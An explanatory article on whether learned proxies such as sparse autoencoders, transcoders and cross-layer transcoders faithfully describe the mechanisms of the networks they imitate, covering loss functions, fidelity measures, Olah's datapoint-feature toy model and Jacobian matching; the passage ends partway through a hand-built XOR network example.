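# Faithfulness of explanations from learned proxies in neural network interpretability

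## What is a learned proxy, and what would make its explanation faithful?

Neural network interpretability is the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, but training sets the unlabeled numbers inside it, often many billions of them. Many current methods are therefore indirect. Researchers train a second module to imitate part of the network, or to read information out of it, and then study that module. The second module is called a *learned proxy*, and the network being explained is the *original model*.

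Because the proxy is also trained, it may reach the right answers in a different way from the original model. An accurate description of the proxy would then be wrong about the original model.

### Activations, neurons and dictionaries

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Each layer in turn computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running total is the *residual stream*, which at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. *Activations* are the numbers a network computes on a particular input, whereas its weights stay the same for all inputs.

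Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get the vector that it adds to the residual stream. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's *neurons*.

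Single neurons are often hard to interpret because many respond strongly to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction spread over many neurons and letting the directions overlap. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with mixed responses can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. The hypothesis nonetheless led researchers to train dictionaries, which are large sets of directions from which a few at a time add up to any given activation vector. Each entry in a dictionary is a *feature*, which has a direction that it detects, a direction that it writes and, on each input, an activation that measures how strongly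 it is present.

Some researchers question whether neurons are such poor units. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that in Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, the strongest activations of single neurons were about as easy to interpret as those of dictionary features. Neurons were harder to interpret only when the sample included weaker activations.

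### The families of proxy

Some proxies imitate a whole model using only its inputs and outputs. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the best-known case, LIME, which explains one decision at a time. If a classifier calls a film review negative, LIME makes many altered copies of the review, records the classifier's score on each, and fits a linear formula with one weight per word. The formula has to match the classifier's outputs only for texts similar to that review.

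A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is trained to reconstruct the activations at one place in the network from a few active features. This reconstruction describes what an activation vector contains, but not the weights that produced it.

A *transcoder* stands in for a layer, usually an MLP, by predicting the layer's output from its input, again through a few active features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) gave the method its first thorough test in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, and they stress that a transcoder differs from an SAE only in its training target. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic developed the *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) in *Circuit Tracing*. Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Researchers can replace the original MLPs with transcoders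 or a CLT and run the result, which is called a *replacement model*.

A *probe* is a small classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label they choose, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. It does not replace any part of the model. Sawant and Krejčí note that a probe can detect information in a layer without explaining how the model uses that information to produce its output.

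An *activation verbalizer* is a language model fine-tuned to describe another model's activations in words. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers typically start from a copy of the model being explained, which usually works better than starting from a different one. The training target is text, typically the description or answer that the training set pairs with each activation.

### What the training objectives reward

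The objectives for SAEs and transcoders are short enough to read term by term. For an SAE, let $h$ be an activation vector:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the direction that one feature detects, and the bias $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ shifts the point at which each feature switches on. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the list $z$ holds the feature activations, most of them zero if training goes well. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature writes, and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant vector. Training tries to minimize the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}}$. Its first term is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version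 $\hat{h}$. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by $\lambda$, which sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy.

Researchers want a low *L0*, the average number of features active on an input. But L0 is based on a count, which changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient, so training penalizes the sum of the activations instead. Gradient descent minimizes this penalty as written, so an SAE could lower it without becoming sparser by shrinking all its activations and lengthening all its decoder columns to compensate. Researchers usually hold the columns at unit length to prevent this.

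For a transcoder, let $x$ be the vector that enters an MLP. The encoder now reads $x$, so that $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$, and the target is what the MLP makes of it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TC}} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - (W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}})\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

A CLT has a set of feature activations $z^{k}$ at every layer $k$, and it rebuilds the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ of layer $\ell$ from all the features at or before that layer:

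$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, z^{k}$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k\to\ell}$ contains the directions in which features at layer $k$ write to layer $\ell$. The loss is the sum of the squared errors $\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2$ over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty levels off for large activations, which makes it closer to a count of active features.

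In all of these formulas, the original model appears only as a target vector ($h$, $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ or $y^{\ell}$). The formulas don't include its weight matrices, its neurons or the order of its computations. Two proxies that output the same vectors with the same sparsity penalty therefore get the same loss, even if only one copies the MLP's mechanism. The penalty can also favor a proxy that uses a different mechanism from the original, if that mechanism fits as well and needs fewer active features. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) constructs a small absolute-value network where this happens.

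Olah argues that there is a limit to how much a proxy's computation can differ from the model's. A single-layer transcoder has to reproduce the true residual stream after that layer using only one nonlinearity. Similarly, someone who had to match the memory contents of a sorting algorithm after every step would more or less have to run that algorithm. This argument is good for a chain of per-layer transcoders but weaker for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features at layer one can write directly to layer ten. It also does little to rule out differences within a single layer, which is where the proxy in Olah's own example goes wrong.

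### Measures of agreement

*Reconstruction* is how closely a proxy's output vectors match the original's. The common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the original vectors from their mean. One minus that number is the fraction of variance explained.

Suppose an MLP's outputs have two entries, and the later layers choose between two next words by the sign of the second entry. On four inputs, the MLP produces (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The mean is (0, 0), and each vector lies at a squared distance of 101 from it, for a total of 404. A proxy that outputs (10, 0), (10, 0), (−10, 0) and (−10, 0) has a squared error of 1 on each input, or 4 in total. It leaves 4/404 of the variance unexplained and so explains about 99%. But because it erases the second entry, the later layers can only guess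 between the two words. A proxy that halved the first entry and kept the second would have a total squared error of 100 and explain only about 75% of the variance, yet the later layers would still choose the same word on every input.

*Replacement fidelity* measures how closely the replacement model's next-token probabilities match the original's. The simplest score is how often the two models agree on the most likely token. A finer one is the KL divergence, $\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$, where $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the probabilities that the original and the replacement give to token $t$. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the replacement gives them 0.6 and 0.4, they agree on the top token, but the KL divergence is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms).

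In real models too, one proxy can have worse reconstruction than another but better replacement fidelity. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a simple proxy for Gemma 3 4B by keeping only the most active neurons of each MLP. On its own it did badly on both measures, and its unexplained fraction of variance was above 1, which is worse than always outputting the mean. They then trained one linear map to correct its output. The KL divergence dropped below that of transcoders, while the unexplained variance stayed well above theirs. The comparison may favor the neurons somewhat, because the map's training objective included the KL divergence and the standard transcoder objective does not. Even so, a good part of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

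Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement on the top token for a replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Ameisen and colleagues got about 50% when their largest CLT replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model, but they tested only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy ones. The CLT's normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features.

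An SAE can be trained for fidelity directly by replacing the reconstruction error in its loss with the KL divergence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), another survey, covers SAEs of this type. They damage the model's predictions less at the same L0, but when the KL divergence is used alone, the computation follows different paths from the original model's. An SAE can therefore score higher on fidelity while giving a worse account of the mechanism.

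A proxy is *mechanistically faithful* if it reaches its output by the same intermediate steps as the original model. Neither of the other measures implies this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even with zero error on the training data, their CLT could have learned a different function that departs from the model on unfamiliar inputs. They hope that broad training data and layer-by-layer targets reduce this risk, but they do not claim a guarantee. Testing on unfamiliar inputs would catch some unfaithful proxies but not all, because two systems can produce the same outputs by different steps. Georg Lange, who has studied unfaithful CLTs, gives the example of two systems that multiply $x$ by $y$. One adds up $y$ copies of $x$ and the other uses the method taught in school, but if both are perfect, they agree on every pair of numbers.

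A proxy's outputs can match the original model's exactly by construction. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and the normalization and add back the CLT's error at each layer, which guarantees an exact match even if the CLT is bad. Evidence about mechanism therefore has to come from elsewhere, mainly from *interventions*, in which researchers change an internal state of the original model, observe the effect on its output, and check whether the proxy predicted it.

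*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a testbed where researchers know the true features and can check a proxy against them directly. A transcoder there reached a normalized error of 0.01, and the directions it wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, an angle of about 45 degrees. An SAE did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465. Better reconstruction went with better features in this comparison, but it was far from enough to get the features right.

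Plausibility to a human reader is different from faithfulness. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both for the same layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model. Without knowing which proxy each feature came from, they looked at the texts that activated it most, and judged 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's to be interpretable. This fairly tests whether a feature responds to something people recognise. But the original model only supplies the activations, so an artifact of the transcoder's training could easily be judged interpretable too.

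A plausible label can also be wrong about the proxy. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they plotted each feature's activity over every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they had misread some features when they looked only at text examples. One feature had seemed to represent sums ending in 5, but it fired specifically when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9.

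### Representation and computation

How much this matters depends on whether the proxy models a representation or a computation. Olah draws this distinction and admits that he underrated it when the field moved from SAEs to transcoders.

Using features to model a representation means choosing a basis, a set of directions for describing a vector. The activation (3, 1) is three units of (1, 0) plus one of (0, 1), but it is also two units of (1, 1) plus one of (1, −1). Both descriptions are true, and a researcher may prefer the one whose directions are meaningful. A poor choice can make the model's computation hard to follow, but in Olah's view it doesn't mislead anyone about what the activations contain.

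That defence covers less than people sometimes want from an SAE. Barez and colleagues discuss the problem of identifiability, which arises when a dictionary's directions overlap a great deal. Different sparse combinations can then produce the same activation, and good reconstruction does not show which of them, if any, the model uses. Good reconstruction therefore supports calling a feature a valid way to write a vector down, but calling it a concept that the model uses is a claim about computation and needs further evidence.

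Transcoders make that kind of claim from the start, and it is what makes them attractive. With SAE features before and after an MLP, the influence of one on another runs through the neurons in between and varies from input to input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the case of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one input may show that it activates a later feature, and leave open whether English surnames would do the same. With transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ is

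$$z_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big)$$

where $z_i(x)$ is the earlier feature's activation, $d_i$ the direction that it writes and $e_j$ the direction that the later feature detects. The product $d_i \cdot e_j$ is the same for every input, so it reads like a general rule about the model. But both vectors are weights of the proxy. If the original MLP gets from its input to its output by another route, the rule is false of it, however well the outputs agree.

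The proxy can be wrong in two ways, by adding a concept or by omitting a step. It adds a concept when it has a feature for something the original model never singles out, like the memorized data point in Olah's toy example. Ameisen and colleagues give a likely example of an omitted step, from a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's counterpart to Zagreb and Croatia. Per-layer transcoders showed a path through seven Copenhagen features in succession, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The CLT put all the Copenhagen features at layer one and did not show this interaction. Per-layer transcoders are proxies too, so this does not prove that the original model takes those steps, and Ameisen and colleagues call the CLT unfaithful only to the extent that the original model does take them.

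Olah distinguishes these problems from needless complexity. A dictionary that splits one continuous quantity into many narrow features makes the model harder to understand without misdescribing it. Missing concepts are also less likely to mislead, because the proxy cannot reconstruct vectors that contain them and researchers can see the reconstruction error rise. By contrast, a proxy can add a concept or omit a step and still output exactly the right vectors.

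## How can a proxy match the model and still contain a concept the model lacks?

The loss functions for SAEs and transcoders compare only outputs, and only on the training inputs. Among mechanisms that fit about equally well, the sparsity penalty favors the one with the fewest active features. So if the original model's mechanism is not the sparsest that fits, training will tend to find a different one, and some of its features may correspond to nothing in the original.

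This argument assumes that several mechanisms can give the same outputs. Olah illustrates this with sorting algorithms. Insertion sort goes through a list one number at a time and moves each into its place among those before it. Selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it to the front, then does the same with the rest of the list. Both turn 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, and nobody could tell from the sorted lists which algorithm produced them.

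Olah replies that a transcoder has to match the original after every layer. For the sorting programs, this means comparing the lists after every pass. After one pass over 3, 2, 1, insertion sort has 2, 3, 1, while selection sort already has 1, 2, 3. This comparison narrows the choice, but only on inputs where the intermediate states differ. Starting from 2, 1, 3, both programs have 1, 2, 3 after the first pass, and neither changes it after that.

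Still, having to match more of the computation seems to help. In the *Sparse Transformer* testbed, transcoder features came closer to the true features than SAE features did. The paper suggests that this is because a transcoder has to reproduce what the layer does to its input, while an SAE can rebuild activations from any convenient directions.

Networks trained on the same task can also differ in mechanism. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, cite earlier studies in which small models trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) learned qualitatively different algorithms. A proxy trained on a network's outputs can presumably also use a different algorithm from the network's.

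### Proxies for whole models

Long before transformers, researchers trained simple models, usually called surrogates, to imitate neural networks. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a network into a decision tree. TREPAN runs the network on each training example and fits the tree to the network's outputs instead of the true labels. When few real examples reach a branch of the tree, it generates more that satisfy the conditions on that branch and uses the network to classify those too.

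Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity as the share of test examples that the tree and the network classified the same way. On four data sets, trees with at most 15 decision points had fidelities between 85.7% and 95.9%. Fidelity on the heart disease data was 94.1%, so the tree and the network disagreed on about six patients in a hundred. For those patients, the tree explains a diagnosis that the network did not make.

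Even where the tree and the network agree, they may reach the same output in different ways. A TREPAN tree can contain a test such as "at least two of these three conditions hold". The algorithm treats the network as a black box, which Craven and Shavlik count as an advantage because it then works on any architecture. But it therefore can't check whether the network computes anything like that test, and they didn't claim that the network does. They used "concept" to mean the network's function from inputs to classes, and agreement on outputs is the right goal for that.

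LIME, the method that fits a linear formula around one decision, has a similar standard. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) draw on LIME's creators to define a completely faithful surrogate as one that reproduces the model's output on every possible input. This standard is very demanding because it covers every input, but it still compares only outputs.

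Kumar and Ahuja also show how a score of this kind can fail. They studied methods that explain an image classifier with a list of concepts, such as a car's tires or headlights, weighted by importance. Earlier tests used the concepts to rebuild one of the classifier's internal vectors, in one case with an extra trained network, and then ran the rest of the classifier on the result. Kumar and Ahuja replaced more and more of the explanation with random concepts, which should lower its score, and the earlier tests failed this check. Presumably, a flexible enough step between the concepts and the output can make up for meaningless concepts, so the score is weak evidence that the classifier has them. Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, which uses a fixed linear formula for that step, passed the check.

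In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining black boxes when the stakes are high and to use interpretable models instead. Defenses of simple models, such as *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026), still cite her article. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) give one reason to think that people can often make this switch without losing much accuracy. On many tasks, different models reach nearly the same accuracy while relying on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, so one of them may well be interpretable.

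The Rashomon effect is also a reason to distrust proxies, because a tree that performs as well as a network may use different features. This evidence is indirect, though, since two equally accurate models can make different mistakes, whereas a proxy has to match the original's answers case by case. Rudin's alternative, using inherently interpretable models, isn't much help to someone who needs to understand an existing language model, and Kumar and Ahuja note that such models often perform worse than black boxes.

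A high fidelity score can also leave out the part of a model that someone cares about. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear formula to the predictions of a small network that estimated medical insurance costs. The formula accounted for 92% of the variance in the network's predictions. Against the actual costs it accounted for only 67%, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for an ordinary linear regression trained on the costs directly. So the formula captured most of what the network said and still did worse than a line fitted without the network's help. (TREPAN went the other way: its trees were more accurate than trees trained on the data directly, on all four data sets.)

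This shows how much the last 8% can matter, though it doesn't make the formula unfaithful to the network, because fidelity doesn't measure accuracy. Eshbaugh then trained on houses from the middle 80% of the income range in California and tested on the top and bottom tenths. In the bottom tenth, the share of the network's variance that the formula captured fell to 29%. In the top tenth, it was about 65%, the same as in the middle, even though the formula went from predicting prices clearly worse than the network in the middle to predicting them better in the top tenth.

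Friedman and colleagues tested whether a simplified model keeps matching the original on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers on strings of brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep, and tested whether the models could predict the right closing bracket. To do that, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The second attention layer in these models finds this bracket by comparing vectors that carry information about nesting depth. Friedman and colleagues simplified the models by reducing those vectors to a few main directions, computed from a sample of training data.

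With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. The reduced vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed for the new patterns.

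A different simplification, which forced the second layer to attend only to the highest-scoring position, erred in the opposite direction. The simplified model matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better. Anyone who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

Friedman and colleagues also found gaps when they trained a four-layer model to complete Java code and tested it on other programming languages. Simplifying one attention head, which seemed to copy words from earlier in the text, cut agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the unseen languages. These models are all small, and the experiments simplified one component at a time.

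In most of these cases the proxy lost something that the original had. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to a model organism in biology, in that findings from either carry over only if the substitute works like the original. Olah's toy model shows how a proxy can also differ from the original by gaining a feature of its own.

### A feature for one data point

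The original in Olah's toy is a network simple enough to write down. It takes the absolute value of each entry of its input, using two neurons per entry:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

One neuron fires when the entry is positive and the other when it is negative. Most entries of a typical input are zero, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. When Olah trained a transcoder on such inputs, it recovered the original's neurons almost exactly, so sparsity pressure alone did not produce a false mechanism here. He used a sparsity penalty that levels off for large activations, because the ordinary penalty on the sum of activations gave messier results with duplicate features.

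He then made one input recur. Some fraction of the time the transcoder received the point $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$ in place of a random input. The original network was the same as before and has no special treatment for $p$. But the transcoder learned a new feature, which adds to the output

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

where $\lambda$ and $b$ are numbers set by training. Olah calls this a *datapoint feature*. It detects $p$ and writes $p$.

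Setting $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$ shows why training would favor it. These values and the calculations below are illustrations, not Olah's measurements. The product $p \cdot x$ is the sum of the first three entries of $x$. At $p$ it equals 3, so the feature's activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(3 - 2) = 1$ and its output is $(1, 1, 1, 0, \ldots)$, which is exactly right. The feature hardly ever fires on random inputs, because the first three entries can't add up to more than 2 unless all three are positive.

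The faithful solution needs three active features at $p$, one for each entry, while the datapoint solution needs only one. If $p$ makes up 5% of the data, the datapoint solution uses 0.1 fewer active features per input on average. If random inputs activate one feature each on average, L0 falls from $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 3 = 1.10$ to $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 1 = 1.00$, a reduction of about 9%. An ordinary penalty on the sum of activations would also favor the datapoint feature, though by less. With decoder columns of unit length, the total activation at $p$ is 3 for the three faithful features and $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, for the datapoint feature.

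This saving makes the three ordinary features less accurate on other inputs. They would normally fire at $p$ too, so training has to tilt the directions they detect to stop them from firing there. In Olah's experiment with 5% repetition, these features had turned so that they no longer fired at $p$. Suppose that the feature for the first entry now detects $(1, -\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2}, 0, \ldots)$. It does not fire at $p$ and is still correct when only the first entry is positive and the others are zero. But on $(0, -1, 0, \ldots)$ it fires at half strength when it should be off. Either other features cancel that mistake or some error remains. The datapoint feature is worth having only if $p$ recurs often enough, and sparsity matters enough, to outweigh this drawback.

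The proxy and the original also differ on inputs near $p$. At $x = (1, 1, 0.5, 0, \ldots)$ the original outputs $x$ unchanged, because no entry is negative. If only the datapoint feature fires, its activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2.5 - 2) = 0.5$ and the output is $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, \ldots)$. The first two entries are each 0.5 too small, for a squared error of 0.5. Tilted features like the one above would fire weakly and bring the output to $(0.75, 0.75, 0.5, 0, \ldots)$, which is closer but still wrong. Random inputs rarely fall near $p$, so these errors add little to the training loss.

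The network handles each entry separately, so anyone who read the transcoder's features as a description of the network would wrongly conclude that it detects the first three entries occurring together.

According to Olah, for a transcoder to form a datapoint feature that the original model lacks, its training data must repeat the point and its training must penalize active features. When he varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, their product determined whether datapoint features formed. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which the saving in the loss is roughly the penalty's strength times the fraction of repeats times the number of features saved.

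To measure memorization, Olah took each feature $f$ and its contribution $c_f(p)$ to the output at $p$, which is its activation times the direction that it writes. He then computed

$$m(f, p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(c_f(p) \cdot \hat{p} \;-\; \max_{j \le 3}\; c_f(p) \cdot e_j\Big)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is $p$ scaled to length one and $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The formula asks whether the contribution looks more like the whole of $p$ than like any single entry of it. For the datapoint feature in the illustration, the contribution is $p$ itself, so the score is $\sqrt{3} - 1$, or about 0.73. For a faithful feature that writes $(1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, the first term is 0.58 and the second is 1, and the ReLU turns the negative difference into 0. Adding up the scores of all the features gives the transcoder's total memorization.

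Olah calls this measure crude. It is good enough for the toy example, but it requires knowing both the repeated point and the features a faithful transcoder should have, and researchers know neither for a language model.

Language-model transcoders seem to meet both conditions, since their training includes sparsity pressure and ordinary text is full of repeated passages and stock phrases. But as Olah says, language models very likely memorize some of their data too, and a datapoint feature for that memorized data is accurate. If a transcoder has a feature for the opening of a software license, we can't tell from the feature alone whether the model memorized the license or only the transcoder did.

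The CLT feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 may be a related case, since it works like a single cell in an addition table. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues accept that such a table is accurate in a sense. But they think it misses important structure, because other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can do arithmetic on them. If so, the individual cells belong to the transcoder and not to the model. This is less certain than in the toy example, because nobody knows how the model actually adds.

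### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

Olah's proposed remedy adds a term to the training loss that compares how the transcoder and the original respond to small changes. The *Jacobian* of a layer is the matrix of its derivatives. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ says how fast output $i$ changes when input $j$ changes slightly. At $p$, for the first three entries, the original's Jacobian and that of the datapoint feature from the illustration are

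$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Lowering the first input from 1 to 0.99 lowers only the first output of the original. In the transcoder, it lowers all three outputs because they all depend on the same sum. The original and the transcoder have identical outputs at $p$ but very different derivatives there.

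*Jacobian matching* penalizes the squared difference between the matrices, added up over all entries:

$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\|_F^2$$

In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. In a language model the matrices are too large to compute in full at every training step. A layer that reads and writes vectors of 4,000 numbers has a Jacobian with 16 million entries for each token. Olah therefore estimates the penalty with random vectors:

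$$\mathbb{E}_v\; K\,\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\,v - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\,v\|_2^2$$

Here $v$ is a random direction in which to nudge the input, $\mathbb{E}_v$ is the average over many such directions, and $K$ is a constant that corrects for their length. Each product $Jv$ is a single vector, which backpropagation (the standard method for calculating derivatives in neural networks) can produce with little computation.

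The estimate works on the toy matrices. If each entry of $v$ is +1 or −1 at random, $K$ is 1. All three signs agree one time in four, and the squared difference is then 12. Otherwise it is 4. The average is $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 12 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 4 = 6$, which equals the full penalty.

Derivatives still depend only on a layer's outputs. If two mechanisms give the same outputs on every input near the training data, they have the same Jacobians there, and the penalty can't distinguish them. The penalty does check inputs slightly away from the training data, in directions in which the data may never vary. This is enough to detect the datapoint feature, whose outputs become wrong as soon as the input moves away from $p$.

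Olah gives a reason to expect more from comparing Jacobians for ReLU layers. Comparing weights directly doesn't work well, because reordering a layer's neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights while halving its output weights, changes the weights without changing what the layer computes. The Jacobian stays the same under both changes. For a ReLU layer, it is a sum with one term for each active neuron, the product of that neuron's output and input weights. As the input varies, neurons switch on and off and their terms enter and leave the sum, so the Jacobians on many inputs together give a good deal of information about the individual neurons.

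In the toy example, the extra penalty removed the datapoint feature but did not fully restore the faithful solution, because the features for the first three entries were still slightly tilted.

A transcoder can also satisfy the penalty without becoming faithful. Olah observed features with large weights and very negative biases, which barely fire but have a large effect on the derivatives. Suppose the transcoder keeps the datapoint feature and gains a feature that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.999)$ and writes $(0, -1, -1, 0, \ldots)$. At $p$ its activation is only 0.001, so the outputs hardly change, but it subtracts 1 from two of the Jacobian entries that should be zero. Two more such features, one for the second input and one for the third, correct the rest. The Jacobian at $p$ is then exactly the identity, even though the transcoder still contains the false feature.

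A penalty on the sum of activations barely penalizes this trick, because three activations of 0.001 add almost nothing to the sum. A penalty on the number of active features would penalize it more, because four are active at $p$, compared with three in the faithful solution. Olah found that his leveling-off penalty, which is closer to a count, helped significantly.

Olah also suggests penalizing each active feature by the length of its input weights times the length of its output weights. In this illustration, the faithful solution would have a penalty of 3. The datapoint feature alone would also have a penalty of 3, and the three helpers would bring the total to about 7.2. The suggestion would therefore penalize the trick more than the faithful solution, at least here, but Olah reports no test of it.

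A perfect match may also be the wrong goal. If superposition is real, several concepts share each neuron. Olah imagines a single active concept that the model spreads over ten neurons. The layer's Jacobian should then have one strong direction of response for that concept and nine weak ones, because the same neurons also help represent other things. A transcoder trained to reproduce all ten directions would use features to represent the nine side effects.

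Lindsey and colleagues point out that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian, the number of independent directions in which it can respond, is at most the number of active features. The original MLP has no such limit, so some mismatch is unavoidable if the transcoder is sparse enough. If Olah is right about superposition, some of that mismatch is harmless. But neither argument shows how much, so a middling score could reflect harmless mismatch, a wrong mechanism or both.

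Olah describes the note as very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The note covers one small function with one repeated point. He mentions that colleagues at Anthropic have been working on how the ideas relate to real models, but the note does not include that work.

Other research on language models has used the Jacobian as a measurement. Lindsey and colleagues found that transcoders' Jacobians matched the original's less well as the transcoders grew, and they got better matches by changing the proxy's architecture, without adding a Jacobian term to the loss. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an alignment of about 0.3 on Gemma 3 4B, where 1 would be perfect. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* does use the Jacobian in training, but to make the matrix that connects two sets of SAE features sparse, so that the computation between them is easier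 to read. It therefore seems to be an open question whether Olah's penalty would remove false features from a language-model transcoder. The penalty also compares one layer with its replacement, so it would not obviously help with cross-layer transcoders that move the computation of later layers into earlier ones.

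## Can a proxy hide steps that the model takes?

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can leave out a step that the original model takes. For example, a feature in layer 0 can write directly to layer 1, supplying a result that the original model only computes in layer 1. A transcoder can also add a feature that the original network did not have, as in Olah's toy example.

Lange and colleagues (2026) showed in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that a proxy can hide steps that the model takes. They used a network whose weights they had set by hand, so they knew its mechanism.

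### A two-step network and its one-step proxy

The network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the whole expression is true for 4 of the 16 possible inputs. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

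The neuron $e$ outputs 1 when $a$ is +1 and $b$ is −1, and $f$ outputs 1 in the opposite case. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both output 0. So $e+f$ is 1 exactly when a XOR b is true, and $g+h$ does the same for c XOR d. Layer 1 has a single neuron, which combines the two results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The expression is true for the input (+1, −1, −1, +1). In layer 0, $e$ and $h$ are both $\mathrm{ReLU}(1+1-1) = 1$, while $f$ and $g$ are 0. In layer 1, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(2-1) = 1$. Changing $c$ to +1 makes $c$ XOR $d$ false, so only $e$ is 1 and $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-1) = 0$.

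Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so the inputs $a$ to $d$ are still there when layer 1 runs, but that layer's neuron reads only $e$ to $h$.

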